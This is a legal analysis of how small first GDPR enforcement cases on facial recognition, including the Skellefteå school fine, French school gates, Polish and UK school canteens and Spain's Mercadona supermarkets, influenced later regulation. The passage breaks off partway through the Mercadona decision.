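# How Small First Enforcement Cases Shape the Regulation of New AI Capabilities

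## What a first enforcement decision can and cannot settle

A first enforcement case is the earliest formal decision in which a public authority applies existing law to a particular use of a new technology. Several of these cases in artificial intelligence, especially in face recognition, have concerned modest users, such as a Swedish school that recorded one class's attendance by camera, a Spanish supermarket chain, and a young American company that sold a search engine for faces. Larger organisations took up the same capabilities, and legislators wrote new rules for them. How much the early decisions influenced the later rules is partly a question of fact, which differs from case to case, and partly a question of law, because a single decision has much less formal legal force than headlines about a fine suggest.

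Most of the cases arose under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied in every member state since May 2018. After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version, the UK GDPR.

### What the GDPR asks of a face-recognition system

A gym might replace its membership cards with a camera at the door. The software turns each member's face into a template, a string of numbers that it compares with the face of each person who arrives. The gym company decides why and how to use the members' data, so it is the controller, the organisation responsible for that use. A supplier that runs the software on the gym's behalf is a processor, which has narrower duties.

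The template is biometric data, which means personal data that result from technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits and allow the unique identification of a person. The photograph on the old membership card was not biometric data, because Recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, says a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow unique identification. *Recital 51 UK GDPR*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the recital.

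Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify a person, as it prohibits using data on health, religion or ethnic origin. According to the recital, such data are by nature sensitive for fundamental rights, and their use can create significant risks. A gym member also cannot replace a face the way they can replace a lost card. Of the ten exceptions to the ban, the gym can realistically rely only on its members' explicit consent. A public body may instead rely on a statute that permits the use for reasons of substantial public interest, provided the statute is proportionate and contains safeguards. Member states may add their own conditions for biometric data, so the rules can differ between countries.

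Every use of personal data, sensitive or not, needs a legal basis under Article 6, even when an exception to the ban applies. The six bases are consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests that outweigh those of the people concerned. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks, so a school, for example, has to argue mainly from consent or its public task.

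The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any use that is likely to create a high risk, in particular where the controller processes sensitive data on a large scale or systematically monitors a public place. The controller must describe the planned use, assess its necessity, proportionality and risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. If a high risk would remain, the controller must consult the authority before starting.

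Many of these rules depend on terms that are open to interpretation. Consent must be "freely given", for example, but it is unclear whether a gym member gives it freely when the only alternative to the camera is a slow queue at reception. "Necessary" and "large scale" raise the same difficulty. A small case can matter a good deal if the authority interprets one of these terms for the first time. But an authority that finds no impact assessment can rule against the gym for that reason alone, which settles very little because it leaves open whether a gym with a careful assessment could run the same camera. The grounds of a first decision therefore deserve more attention than the outcome.

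### Who enforces the rules, and with what powers

Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator with power over its own territory. Sweden's is IMY (Datainspektionen until 2021) and Spain's is the AEPD. The UK has the ICO, under its own law. The independence of the EU authorities has constitutional rank, and the European Law Blog (2024) points out that they are the only national authorities the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. They investigate complaints and can also open cases on their own initiative.

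An authority can warn a controller that a planned use would probably break the law, which lets it take a position on a technology before it is in use. After a breach it can issue a reprimand, order the controller to make the use comply by a set date, restrict or ban the use, or order the erasure of data. It can also fine the controller, either in addition to these measures or instead of them. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for failings such as a missing impact assessment, and €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal basis, or Article 9, whichever amount is higher in each case. Each member state decides whether its authority may fine public bodies.

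The amount of a fine depends on matters such as the gravity and duration of one controller's breach, the number of people affected and the controller's negligence, so a small fine can accompany a far-reaching interpretation of the law. The absence of a sanction does not amount to approval either. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that an authority may refrain from action where the controller has already taken the necessary measures, according to MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs not always required to fine for GDPR breaches* (2024).

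### Whom a decision binds

Suppose the authority orders the gym to switch off its camera. A rival gym with the same camera has received no order. If the authority has read the GDPR correctly, the rival is breaking the law too, but its duty comes from the GDPR and not from the decision against the first gym. Nothing compels the rival to act until the authority opens a second case. The GDPR's provisions on remedies and fines are also specific to the party concerned. Article 78 gives a person the right to challenge in court a binding decision "concerning them", and the listed factors for setting a fine include earlier breaches by the same controller but not by others.

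A decision in a cross-border case can bind authorities beyond the one that issues it. When a controller established in the EU processes data across several member states, one national authority leads and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, who have four weeks to object. If nobody objects, the decision binds them all. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's authorities sit together, and its ruling binds the authorities involved. In Binding Decision 1/2026, for example, the EDPB (2026) overturned the Belgian authority's dismissal of a complaint about the cookie banner of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. Even then, the authorities are bound only by the outcome of that one dispute. The procedure also does not cover public bodies acting as such, so only the home authority decides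 a case about a school or a town council.

Whether a decision also governs later disputes depends on its force as precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a precedent as a decision with practical, and not merely theoretical, authority over the law. A decision with theoretical authority is good evidence of what the law is, as an experienced colleague's opinion would be. A decision with practical authority changes what later decision-makers have to do. According to *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, an article on the psychology of legal reasoning, the difference appears when a later decision-maker disagrees with a ruling, because the principle of precedent requires her to follow it even if she thinks it wrong. A ruling with that force is a binding precedent. Later decision-makers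 may follow or cite a persuasive precedent, but they are free to reject it. A data protection authority's decision is at most persuasive, both for courts and for other authorities. National administrative law may oblige an authority to treat like cases alike, but no such duty requires it to follow the decisions of another country's authority.

A data protection authority's view has little priority in court, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made clear in *Nemzeti Adatvedelmi es Informacioszabadsag Hatosag* (2023). A Hungarian shareholder had asked a company for the sound recording of its general meeting and received only the parts in which he spoke. The data protection authority refused to intervene, while a civil court found that the company had infringed his right of access. A second Hungarian court, reviewing the authority's refusal, asked the CJEU whose assessment took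 precedence. The CJEU answered that the GDPR gives neither authorities nor courts precedence, and that a court reviewing an authority's decision must be able to examine every relevant question of fact and law. It recognised the danger of contradictory rulings and left member states to regulate the relationship between the two kinds of proceedings. The CJEU confirmed this approach in June 2026 in a dispute over an Austrian doctor-rating website, and Fritz and Duschnig (2026) conclude in *Parallel, not exclusive* that divergent outcomes are to some extent inherent in the system.

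A national appeal court's ruling carries more weight than an authority's decision, though how much more depends on the country. In England and Ireland, lower courts must follow higher ones. Many continental systems have no official doctrine of precedent, yet their judges use earlier decisions in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* suggests this could be an unofficial practice of precedent or a sincere belief that experienced judges on larger benches are more likely to be right. In either kind of system, the ruling is not binding in other countries.

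Only the CJEU can settle the meaning of the GDPR for the whole Union. Any national court may ask it how to interpret EU law, and courts of last instance must do so in some circumstances. *A Constructive Dialogue* (Lenaerts, 2026), by the Court's President, explains that the answer also has authority in all other cases before the courts of any member state where the same rule applies. A CJEU ruling on a gym in Vienna would therefore bind a Portuguese court applying the same rule to a gym in Lisbon, while a decision by the Austrian authority could at most be cited there as an argument.

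### Five routes from one decision to a general rule

The decision does not bind outsiders, so it can affect later law only by other means, the most formal of which is confirmation in court. That requires an appeal, and a small controller with a small fine may find it cheaper to pay, in which case no judge reviews the authority's reasoning. If there is an appeal, even a lower court can refer a question to the CJEU, so a case against a small controller can still lead to a ruling for all member states. A court may also reject the authority's interpretation or uphold the decision on a narrower ground, and then the general rule differs from the one the authority intended.

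Authorities can also turn a decision into guidance. The EDPB issues guidelines to encourage consistent application of the GDPR, and a national authority can advise controllers in its own country. Guidelines do not bind courts, but unlike a decision, they address every controller at once. Two other instruments carry more force than guidelines. Each authority must publish a list of the kinds of processing that require an impact assessment, and it can add a use that has already caused problems. Any authority can also ask the EDPB for an opinion on a matter of general application, and if a competent authority departs from that opinion, the EDPB can issue a binding decision.

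Other authorities follow a decision through a less formal process. A regulator in one country reads another regulator's decision, finds the reasoning good and applies it at home, but nothing guarantees this. Gentile and Lynskey (2022), in *Deficient by Design?*, argue that national approaches to enforcement still differ enough to strain the principle that the law should apply equally to all. The European Law Blog attributes part of the variation to national procedures for handling complaints.

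A legislature can write the result of a case into a statute. Authorities can encourage this under the GDPR, because member states must consult them when preparing legislation on data processing, and the EDPB advises the European Commission on amendments to the GDPR itself. Legislators can also undo an interpretation. The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add to Article 9 an exception for biometric authentication, provided that the means of verification stay under the person's sole control. The EDPB welcomed the exception, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on the wider package of GDPR changes on 21 October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the talks with Parliament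 as still to come. Under such an exception, a gym that kept each template only on the member's own phone might be acting lawfully, whatever an authority had decided about gyms before.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the main new statute on AI. Article 5 lists banned practices, including untargeted scraping, the automatic bulk collection of face images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and have been enforceable since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The GDPR continues to apply alongside them. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written in early 2026 by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, notes that authorities had already acted against some of the listed practices under the GDPR. These cases came before the bans. Legislators may have learned from them, or legislators and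 authorities may have been worried by the same thing.

Finally, organisations may change their conduct to avoid the same outcome, and lawyers sell advice on how to do so. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (2023) collects enforcement decisions on one article of the GDPR and presents them as lessons for other organisations. The VRT ruling settled a dispute between authorities about one complaint, yet the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* calls it unwelcome news for businesses subject to the GDPR. Such caution can go further than the law requires. A gym that stops using its camera after hearing of a fine may have given up a system that a court would have allowed, and no court will then rule on that system.

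### Following a decision, or reading the same text

Agreement between two authorities is weak evidence that one influenced the other. If the Spanish and Swedish authorities each rule against a face-recognition system because no valid exception applies, the simplest explanation is that both followed Article 9 of the GDPR, which bans the use of biometric data for identification without such an exception. Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020), in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance*, found that early decisions most often referred to three articles, on general principles, lawfulness and information security. If authorities rely on the same few provisions in cases of every kind, then two face-recognition decisions that rest on the same provisions are little evidence of influence.

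A later decision is evidence of an earlier one's influence to the extent that its drafters would have been more likely to reach it by following the earlier one than by reading only the law. Four kinds of evidence can help us judge this, and some are better than others.

An express citation is the most direct evidence that one enforcement decision influenced another. It establishes that the later authority knew of the earlier decision, but not that the decision made a difference, since officials also cite colleagues to support conclusions they have already reached. A missing citation proves even less, because no rule requires an authority to cite a foreign one.

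Dates can rule out influence more easily than they can establish it. If one authority finished its investigation before the other published anything, it cannot have copied the published reasoning, although officials who meet at the EDPB may have talked. Publication dates alone can mislead, and the date each investigation opened is often more informative.

Shared wording is evidence that one authority drew on another's decision only when the words come from neither the GDPR nor earlier guidance. Two decisions that both call consent "freely given" are quoting the regulation. A distinctive phrase or an unusual order of argument is stronger evidence, provided it has no common source. For example, if a campaign group files the same complaint in several countries, the authorities can produce near-identical decisions without having read one another's.

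The best evidence that a first decision influenced a later one is that both depart in the same way from what the text alone suggests. For example, the first authority might accept the gym's camera on condition that members can enter with a card at least as fast as with their face, although the GDPR has no rule about entry speed. If a second authority then imposes the same condition, coincidence is hard to believe, especially if that authority had previously accepted slower alternatives. A refusal to follow the first decision can also be evidence of influence, because an authority that explains why its own case differs has treated the earlier decision as something it needed to answer.

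The test is easier to apply to some of the five routes than to others. In an appeal, the link is explicit in the judgment, because the court names the decision under review. For guidelines and statutes, the evidence is in consultation papers, explanatory memoranda and parliamentary debates, where drafters sometimes name the cases they had in mind. Changes of conduct are the hardest to trace, because an organisation that drops a pilot project seldom publishes its reasons. The cost of the system or a complaint from staff may explain the choice just as well as a fine in another country.

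## Sweden's first GDPR fine and later school cases

Anderstorps gymnasium, an upper secondary school in the northern Swedish town of Skellefteå, tested a camera system as a replacement for the roll call. For three weeks a camera filmed 22 pupils from one class as they walked into a classroom, and software compared the images with photographs the school had registered beforehand. Tieto, a Nordic IT company, developed and tested the system with the school, according to Gaidis's *Case Study of the GDPR Violation by the Skellefteå Municipality School Board*, a paper from Brown University. The data controller was the municipality's upper secondary school board, a committee of local politicians.

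The board kept the images and names on an offline computer in a locked cupboard. It asked the pupils' guardians for explicit approval, and pupils who did not want to take part stayed with the roll call. The trial was meant to save time. The board said that taking attendance took ten minutes a lesson and that face recognition would save 17,280 hours a year at this one school, which works out at 103,680 lessons. Forrester's *A Lesson On Facial Recognition, Privacy, And GDPR From The Far North*, a consultancy's blog post, gives the same 17,280 hours as Tieto's figure for all the time that teachers spent on attendance, so the forecast seems to be based on the camera reducing that time to nothing. Tieto had also tried RFID tags, small radio chips that registered pupils when they came near a receiver, but many pupils forgot to bring them.

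SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, reported on the trial on 14 January 2019. On 19 February Datainspektionen, later renamed IMY, sent the board a letter, *Tillsyn* (2019), with a copy of the SVT article and 16 questions. The authority asked, among other things, how the board had weighed proportionality, whether it had carried out an impact assessment and which exception in Article 9 it relied on. It also asked about future use, because SVT had reported that the board was considering it. The board replied on 15 March and sent its last additions on 19 August. The authority issued its decision the next day.

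The authority heard of the trial in Skellefteå through television coverage, but it probably acted because the trial fit its supervision plan for 2019–2020. Individual complaints did not usually lead to an investigation in those years. According to IMY's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2020*, the plan prioritized schools among sectors, face recognition among new phenomena, and consent among legal questions. The trial involved all three. The authority finished its investigation in six months, while the investigations it closed in 2019 took 286 days on average.

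### Why consent failed

In its decision of 20 August, *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019), Datainspektionen first observed that the GDPR contains no exception for pilot projects, so a three-week test has to meet the same requirements as a permanent system. The Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions later objected that schools need to test digital technologies to find out where their limits lie, as Computer Weekly's *Sweden's first GDPR fine sets regulatory tone* reported. The objection has some force, since it is hard to learn how such a system performs in a classroom without trying it in one. The authority did not forbid tests as such, but it rejected every legal ground the board offered, so in effect it came close to banning tests of this use of the technology.

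Consent was the board's main defence. The GDPR defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Recital 43 adds that consent should not serve as a legal basis where there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, in particular where the controller is a public authority and free consent is therefore unlikely. The data protection authority concluded that it had to consider the relationship between pupil and school as well as the choice on offer. Pupils, many of whom are children, depend on the school for their grades, student finance and education, and so for their chances of later work or study.

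The pupils' dependence on the school did not by itself rule out consent, however. The authority cited, without disputing it, a government inquiry's view that schools can sometimes rely on consent, for example when they photograph pupils for an electronic school catalogue or document activities for parents. It treated attendance differently because the school has a duty under public law to check it and the record is of considerable importance to the pupil. In the passage on sensitive data, it also called the attendance check a unilateral measure of control. It therefore rejected consent both as a legal basis under Article 6 and as an exception to the ban on processing biometric data in Article 9.

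Pupils who declined went back to the roll call, and those who agreed could withdraw at any time. The board could therefore argue that refusing had no consequences, but whether consent was free depends on what a pupil could reasonably expect. The teacher who calls one name by hand while the camera registers everyone else may also mark that pupil's work, and a sixteen-year-old may not want to risk lower marks by refusing. Datainspektionen did not make this argument. It inferred from the pupils' relationship with the school that their consent was not free, and cited no evidence about this class, not even how many pupils had declined.

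This makes the reasoning easy for other authorities to apply, because they don't have to interview anyone. It also leaves the reasoning open to challenge, because Recital 43 concerns specific cases in which free consent is unlikely, and "unlikely" seems to leave room for a school to show that its pupils did have a choice. Peter Birgersson, a Deloitte partner quoted in Computer Weekly, nevertheless agreed with the authority that the pupils' dependence ruled out consent.

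It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond attendance. A school canteen that recognises pupils by face or fingerprint falls between the two examples in the decision. The pupils depend on the school just as much, but the school is selling them lunch rather than monitoring them.

### The duty to take attendance and the national exceptions

The board also relied on Swedish legislation, citing the general requirement of efficient administration, the School Act's provisions on absence, and the duty to report truancy to the agency that pays student finance. The authority accepted that the ordinary processing of attendance data is necessary for a task in the public interest, because pupils at upper secondary schools must attend and the head teacher must normally tell a pupil's guardians of an unexcused absence on the same day. But the preparatory works to the Swedish Data Protection Act,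 which supplements the GDPR, require more precise and foreseeable rules as the intrusion grows, and the constitution requires specific support in statute for significant intrusions that amount to surveillance. The School Act obliges schools to keep a register but contains nothing about using biometric data to do so.

The authority considered each Swedish provision under Article 9's exception for substantial public interest. The first lets public bodies process sensitive data that people have sent them when the law requires it, as when an agency must accept and file an email, so it did not apply to a classroom camera. The second lets them process such data to handle a case, but a case normally ends in a decision that affects somebody, and the authority regarded taking attendance as a mere factual act. The third and broadest allows other necessary processing in the substantial public interest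 if it does not intrude unduly on privacy. According to the preparatory works, agencies should not rely on it routinely, and attendance is taken routinely. The authority added that the intrusion was undue anyway, because the board had filmed dependent children in their everyday environment. The Act also prohibits searches that select people on the basis of sensitive data, and the system could not work without such searches.

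An authority in another country could use little of this reasoning, since it rests on Swedish statutes and their preparatory works. If the Swedish parliament passed a law expressly allowing schools to take attendance by face recognition, with safeguards, that would largely remove the objections about missing statutory support. The AI Act's list of banned practices does not mention attendance registers, so the Act would not obviously prohibit such a law, leaving proportionality as the remaining obstacle.

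### Less intrusive methods

Under Article 5, personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires, and Recital 39 allows processing only where other means could not reasonably achieve the purpose. The board argued that checks had shown the manual register was not always correct, and that face recognition met the requirements best of the methods it had tested.

Datainspektionen replied briefly that the camera had seriously intruded on the pupils' privacy, even though the trial was short and involved few pupils, and that schools can check attendance in less intrusive ways. It did not name any of these ways or discuss the board's tests. This is the weakest part of the decision, because pupils left tags at home, which suggests that the board's claim had some substance. The conclusion may still be right, since an alternative can be satisfactory without being as accurate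 as a camera. A register with occasional errors may be good enough if correcting them requires a face template for every pupil. Birgersson suggested passwords or cards, which a pupil can change, unlike a face. Datainspektionen could have made its decision more persuasive to a sceptical school board by making that comparison itself.

### The missing impact assessment

The board did produce a risk assessment, but it concluded that it did not need to assess the sensitive data separately because the guardians had approved, the project supposedly had legal support, the equipment was offline and the data would be deleted. An annex about the "classroom of the future" listed mostly technical drawbacks: the system needed many pictures of each pupil, the camera needed a clear view of everyone present, and a headscarf or other headwear could make identification fail. Nobody seems to have asked what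 this would mean for pupils who wear a headscarf for religious reasons, and the authority did not raise the issue either.

The authority saw several signs that the trial was high-risk. The board had systematically monitored pupils by camera, the data were sensitive and concerned dependent children, and face recognition was a new technology. The board's document did not assess the risks to the pupils' rights or the trial's proportionality, so it did not meet the requirements of Article 35. Because the board had not shown that it had lowered the risk, Article 36 also required it to consult the authority before starting. Sofia Edvardsen of the law firm Sharp Cookie Advisors told Computer Weekly that she had not expected such a strict interpretation.

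*Sanktionsavgift för skola som använde ansiktsigenkänning* (Melander, 2019), a commentary for Swedish municipalities, called the fine seemingly very strict, given the complexity of the legislation and how thoroughly, in Melander's view, the board had prepared. He concluded that the board could have avoided the fine by asking for prior consultation. That is plausible, but consultation would hardly have saved the project, because a better document would not have made the pupils less dependent or provided the statute that was lacking. The missing assessment was only one of several grounds in the Skellefteå decision, which would have gone against the board even without it.

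The board had not needed a camera permit because a classroom, unlike a school's main entrance, is not a place to which the public has access. The decision did not address security or the information given to pupils, although the February letter had included questions about both.

### A fine of 200,000 kronor

The authority fined the board SEK 200,000 (just under €19,000). Sweden limits fines on public bodies to SEK 5 million for failings such as a missing impact assessment and SEK 10 million for breaches of the basic principles or of Article 9. All the breaches concerned the same processing, so the higher limit applied to the total fine. It was 2% of that limit and equal to about SEK 9,100 per pupil.

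The authority could have issued a reprimand for a minor infringement, but it did not consider this one minor because it concerned sensitive data about dependent children whom the school had filmed in their everyday environment. When it set the amount of the fine, it treated these facts and the number of articles the board had infringed as aggravating. It also held that the board had acted intentionally, because the board had processed the data to make its work more efficient. On that reading, almost any planned use of a new system is intentional, whether or not the controller realises that it is breaking the law. The authority also noted that it had learned of the trial from the media. It treated the short period and the small number of pupils as mitigating.

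A commentary from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, considered the fine rather high for 22 pupils, three weeks and a tax-funded body, and expected it to set a high standard for later cases. It calculated that the same percentage of the €20 million limit for companies would have been at least SEK 4.3 million, more than 21 times as much. IMY's later practice suggests a smaller gap. In 2020 it investigated eight healthcare providers that had not properly analysed which staff needed access to patient records, and it reports fines of SEK 2.5 to 4 million for the public providers and SEK 15 to 30 million for three of the four private ones. The private providers' fines were roughly four to twelve times as high, and part of the difference may come from the size of the organisations. The school fine is also no longer high by comparison. Enforcement Tracker's *School in Skellefteå*, an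 entry in a database of GDPR fines, ranks it 38th of 46 in Sweden and 1,123rd of 3,051 overall.

The board had told the authority that it planned to keep using face recognition for attendance, so the authority also issued a warning that this would probably infringe Articles 5 and 9. It was the only GDPR warning the authority issued in 2019, according to its annual report. For other schools, the warning was arguably more informative than the fine. A fine for a past trial could in theory reflect only poor preparation, but the warning did not mention the impact assessment. This implied that the same system would probably still be unlawful even if the board completed a proper assessment.

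### The appeals

The board appealed, with the support of the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions. Controllers appeal most Swedish fines, and IMY's *Årsredovisning 2021* lists appeals against six of that year's eight. The same report describes the 2019 cases as raising important questions of principle on which there was no established practice, which gave the board a reason to seek a court ruling. Melander, who found the decision exceptionally well reasoned, had thought a court was unlikely to reach a different outcome.

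The board lost in the Administrative Court in Stockholm and then in the city's Administrative Court of Appeal, whose judgment became public in June 2021. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021), citing the authority's statement, reported that the appeal court held that the school could not regard the consent as voluntary and therefore could not use it as a legal basis. The court's summary in its annual report (Kammarrätten i Stockholm, 2022) notes that both pupils and guardians had consented. The judges agreed with the authority that the board had infringed the GDPR, and left the fine, its amount and the warning unchanged. The summary lists the case among those appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court.

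On appeal, judges who had the authority's whole reasoning before them confirmed the point about dependence, which is more than most small cases produce. Because the dispute was about whether particular pupils' consent was voluntary, the courts could resolve it without asking the CJEU for a general interpretation. The lower court ruled on another early face-recognition case that autumn. Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm (2021) upheld a fine of SEK 2.5 million on the Swedish police, who had used Clearview AI.

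IMY has since applied the idea beyond schools. In a blog post about a webinar on the subject, it explained that employers, too, can hardly rely on their staff's consent to face recognition at the entrance or for attendance. The reasoning is close to that in the Skellefteå case, because employees depend on an employer for their salary much as pupils depend on a school for their grades, and checking attendance is a form of control in both places.

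On 3 October 2023 IMY (2023) fined Stockholm's education board SEK 800,000 over ordinary cameras at Aspudden school. The fine was four times the one in Skellefteå, although these cameras did not use facial recognition. The authority accepted some daytime surveillance to prevent fires. According to EDPB's *Camera surveillance during daytime is justified at Swedish school to prevent fires*, it objected that the cameras ran around the clock and covered larger areas than their purpose required, and that the school had chosen the wrong legal basis. The authority's proportionality reasoning was more precise than in 2019, because it separated the surveillance that a real risk justified from the rest, whereas in Skellefteå it had only pointed out that other methods existed.

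### School gates in Marseille and Nice

Other authorities almost certainly knew of the Swedish decision. The EDPB published the news on its website that week, and the general press covered it in articles such as Gizmodo's *Sweden's First GDPR Fine Goes to a High School Piloting Facial Recognition*. Law firms also wrote it up for clients, as in Hill Dickinson's *School fined over use of facial recognition*. Many foreign readers probably learned of it from the authority's English press release, IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The two main reasons given in the release are that consent was invalid because of the "clear imbalance" between the parties and that the impact assessment was inadequate. The release does not mention less intrusive methods or the warning.

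The French case began earlier, in December 2018, when the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur voted to try out face recognition at the entrances of two upper secondary schools, one in Marseille and one in Nice. Pupils who agreed would have passed through gates that recognised them. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, and several other organisations challenged the vote before the administrative court in Marseille in February 2019, the same month the Swedish authority sent its letter. The region had meanwhile asked the CNIL, France's data protection authority, for advice and sent it an impact assessment. In October 2019 the CNIL concluded that the project was neither necessary nor proportionate, because a badge check could make the entrances secure and quick with much less intrusion.

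On 27 February 2020, the court annulled the council's vote. It held that the region had exceeded its powers, since schools are responsible for supervising pupils. It also found that the region had not provided sufficient guarantees of free and informed consent, given that the pupils were under the authority of those who ran the schools. Finally, it found that the region had not shown why badges, with video surveillance if necessary, would be inadequate. Neither the CNIL's statement nor the judgment refers to Skellefteå.

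The French reached the same result as Sweden, but independently. The claimants had brought their case six months before the Swedish decision. The CNIL relied on proportionality, which the Swedish authority had treated in a few sentences and left out of its press release, and the court based its ruling partly on a question of regional powers that did not arise in Skellefteå. Only the argument about authority over pupils closely resembles the Swedish one, and it could have come from Recital 43 alone. The French court also made that argument more cautiously, criticising the region for insufficient guarantees, whereas the Swedish authority held that consent could not be a legal basis for this purpose at all.

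The French case is also relevant to Melander's advice. Unlike the board in Skellefteå, the region assessed its project and consulted the authority in advance. This helped it avoid a fine, but the project still did not go ahead.

### Fingerprints and faces in the canteen

From 2015, a primary school in Gdańsk used a fingerprint reader at its canteen entrance to check whether children's lunches were paid for. Hundreds of children used it, with their parents' written consent. Children without a registered fingerprint had to wait until all the others had gone in. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, opened a case in 2018, and in February 2020 it fined the school PLN 20,000, about €4,600, and ordered it to delete the fingerprints. UODO objected mainly that the fingerprints were unnecessary, since the school could identify children by card or by name. It also found that the queuing rule put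 children without a registered fingerprint at a disadvantage.

The Polish authority seemed to have a stronger case against consent than the Swedish one, which had inferred pressure from the school's relationship with its students. In the Polish case there was a concrete penalty for refusing, imposed on young children every day. Yet the administrative court in Warsaw annulled the decision in August 2020, ruling that the parents' explicit consent satisfied Article 9 and that the authority had been wrong to treat the processing as unlawful. The Polish authority had opened its investigation before the trial in Skellefteå became news, and had reached the same result as the Swedish authority for different reasons.

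In October 2021, nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, also started taking canteen payments by face recognition. The council suspended the system within days, after the ICO contacted it. In early 2023 the ICO told the council that it had probably infringed the UK GDPR, but left open the possibility that a school could use the technology lawfully.

Chelmer Valley High School, in the English city of Chelmsford, introduced a similar system in 2023 and received a reprimand from the ICO in July 2024. The school wrote to parents in March 2023 to let them opt their children out, and it treated no reply as consent until November, according to Biometric Update's *UK school reprimanded by ICO for using facial recognition without DPIA*. It did not ask the pupils, most of whom were old enough to decide for themselves. It also started using the system without an impact assessment, which the ICO's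 representative described as "not a tick-box exercise". The ICO made five recommendations and did not impose a fine.

Both this case and Skellefteå involved a missing impact assessment, but that is little evidence that one influenced the other. The two regulators also differed on consent. The ICO objected that the school had asked the wrong people in the wrong way, which makes sense only if pupils could have given valid consent to a proper request. The Swedish authority thought that even a perfectly worded request would have failed because of the pupils' position in relation to the board. British legislation explains part of the difference. In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 allows a school to process a child's biometric data in an automated system only with a parent's written consent. The school must also respect the child's own refusal and offer an alternative. Parliament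 thus assumed that families can consent to biometric systems in schools, provided that they can also refuse. If the ICO had adopted the Swedish view, that part of the Act would have had almost no purpose.

The purpose of the systems may explain the rest. Systems that checked who was present, in Skellefteå and at the French gates, were rejected partly because schools have authority over their pupils. For canteens, the Warsaw court accepted parental consent, and the ICO seems to have thought that consent could work. This matches the Swedish authority's distinction between the attendance register and the school photograph. The pattern should not be credited to the Swedish decision, however, because the EU's data protection authorities had already adopted joint guidelines on consent in April 2018. The guidelines warn that consent to a public authority is often not freely given, but they accept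 it in the example of a public school that asks pupils whether it may print their photographs in a student magazine.

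## Mercadona and facial recognition in shops and airports

Mercadona, Spain's largest supermarket chain, used face recognition on everyone who came in to shop, to find a small number of people whom a court had banned from its premises. It did not ask customers for consent, so the case was about whether a private company could rely on another exception in Article 9, the one for substantial public interest, rather than whether customers could freely refuse.

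### The pilot in 48 supermarkets

On 1 July 2020 Mercadona announced a facial recognition system that it said detected only people with a final conviction and a court order to keep away from a shop or one of its workers. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, already knew of the project and had expressed reservations about its legality, according to Noudiari's *Protección de Datos investiga a Mercadona por su sistema de detección facial*. When the press reported the launch, the AEPD opened an investigation on its own initiative.

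A camera captured the face of each person who entered, and software compared it with the templates of the banned people in about 0.3 seconds. Specialists call this one-to-many identification, because the software searches a list for one face. One-to-one verification compares a face with a single template, as when someone unlocks their phone. After a match, the police were supposed to come to the shop. Mercadona stressed that it did not store anyone else's data.

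The pilot covered 48 shops and ran for several months. *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, notes that the cameras also captured children and the company's staff. Mercadona uninstalled the system in May 2021, according to LetsLaw's *Mercadona sanctioned by the AEPD*.

### A refusal by the criminal courts

By then Mercadona had lost in court. After a robbery at one of its supermarkets, a criminal court in Barcelona banned the offenders from the shop for two years. The company asked to enforce the ban with facial recognition because it thought employees could not do so by recognising the offenders themselves. The judge refused, and on 15 February 2021 the Barcelona Provincial Court dismissed the appeal. Cuatrecasas' *Preventive processing of biometric data* (2021) sets out the arguments on both sides.

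Mercadona argued that the measure was suitable, because it would find the banned people, and necessary, because earlier measures had failed. It also called the measure proportionate, because the system stored nothing about people without a conviction. It added that the GDPR exists to let data move freely as well as to protect it.

The Provincial Court ruled that the system performed identification and that no exception in Article 9 covered it. Mercadona had not asked customers for explicit consent, and the judges doubted that customers could give it, given their weaker bargaining position. They also held that the company was protecting a private interest in the security of its shops. An exception for substantial public interest would need a statute that defined the interest and set conditions for biometric processing, and Spain had no such statute.

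The remark about bargaining power went further than the case required and is debatable, because many customers can shop at another supermarket, whereas a pupil cannot easily change schools to avoid a camera. The point about the missing statute is much stronger, because it follows from the wording of Article 9 and does not depend on how any particular customer feels.

The judges had taken much of this from the AEPD. They relied on a report in which the authority distinguished identification from verification, and they quoted its view that the exception needs a specific law. The security industry had also asked the AEPD whether the Private Security Act allowed firms to add face recognition to video surveillance. So when the authority fined Mercadona five months after the court's order, it was applying a position it had already published and a court had adopted. The two rulings agree, but they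 are not independent readings of the GDPR.

### Why no exception applied

The AEPD issued its decision, PS/00120/2021, in late July 2021. Mercadona had maintained that it was acting in the public interest despite the courts' refusal. It relied mainly on Article 118 of the Spanish Constitution, which obliges everyone to cooperate in carrying out judgments. Mercadona argued that if a court bans a thief from a shop, the shop helps the court by keeping the thief out.

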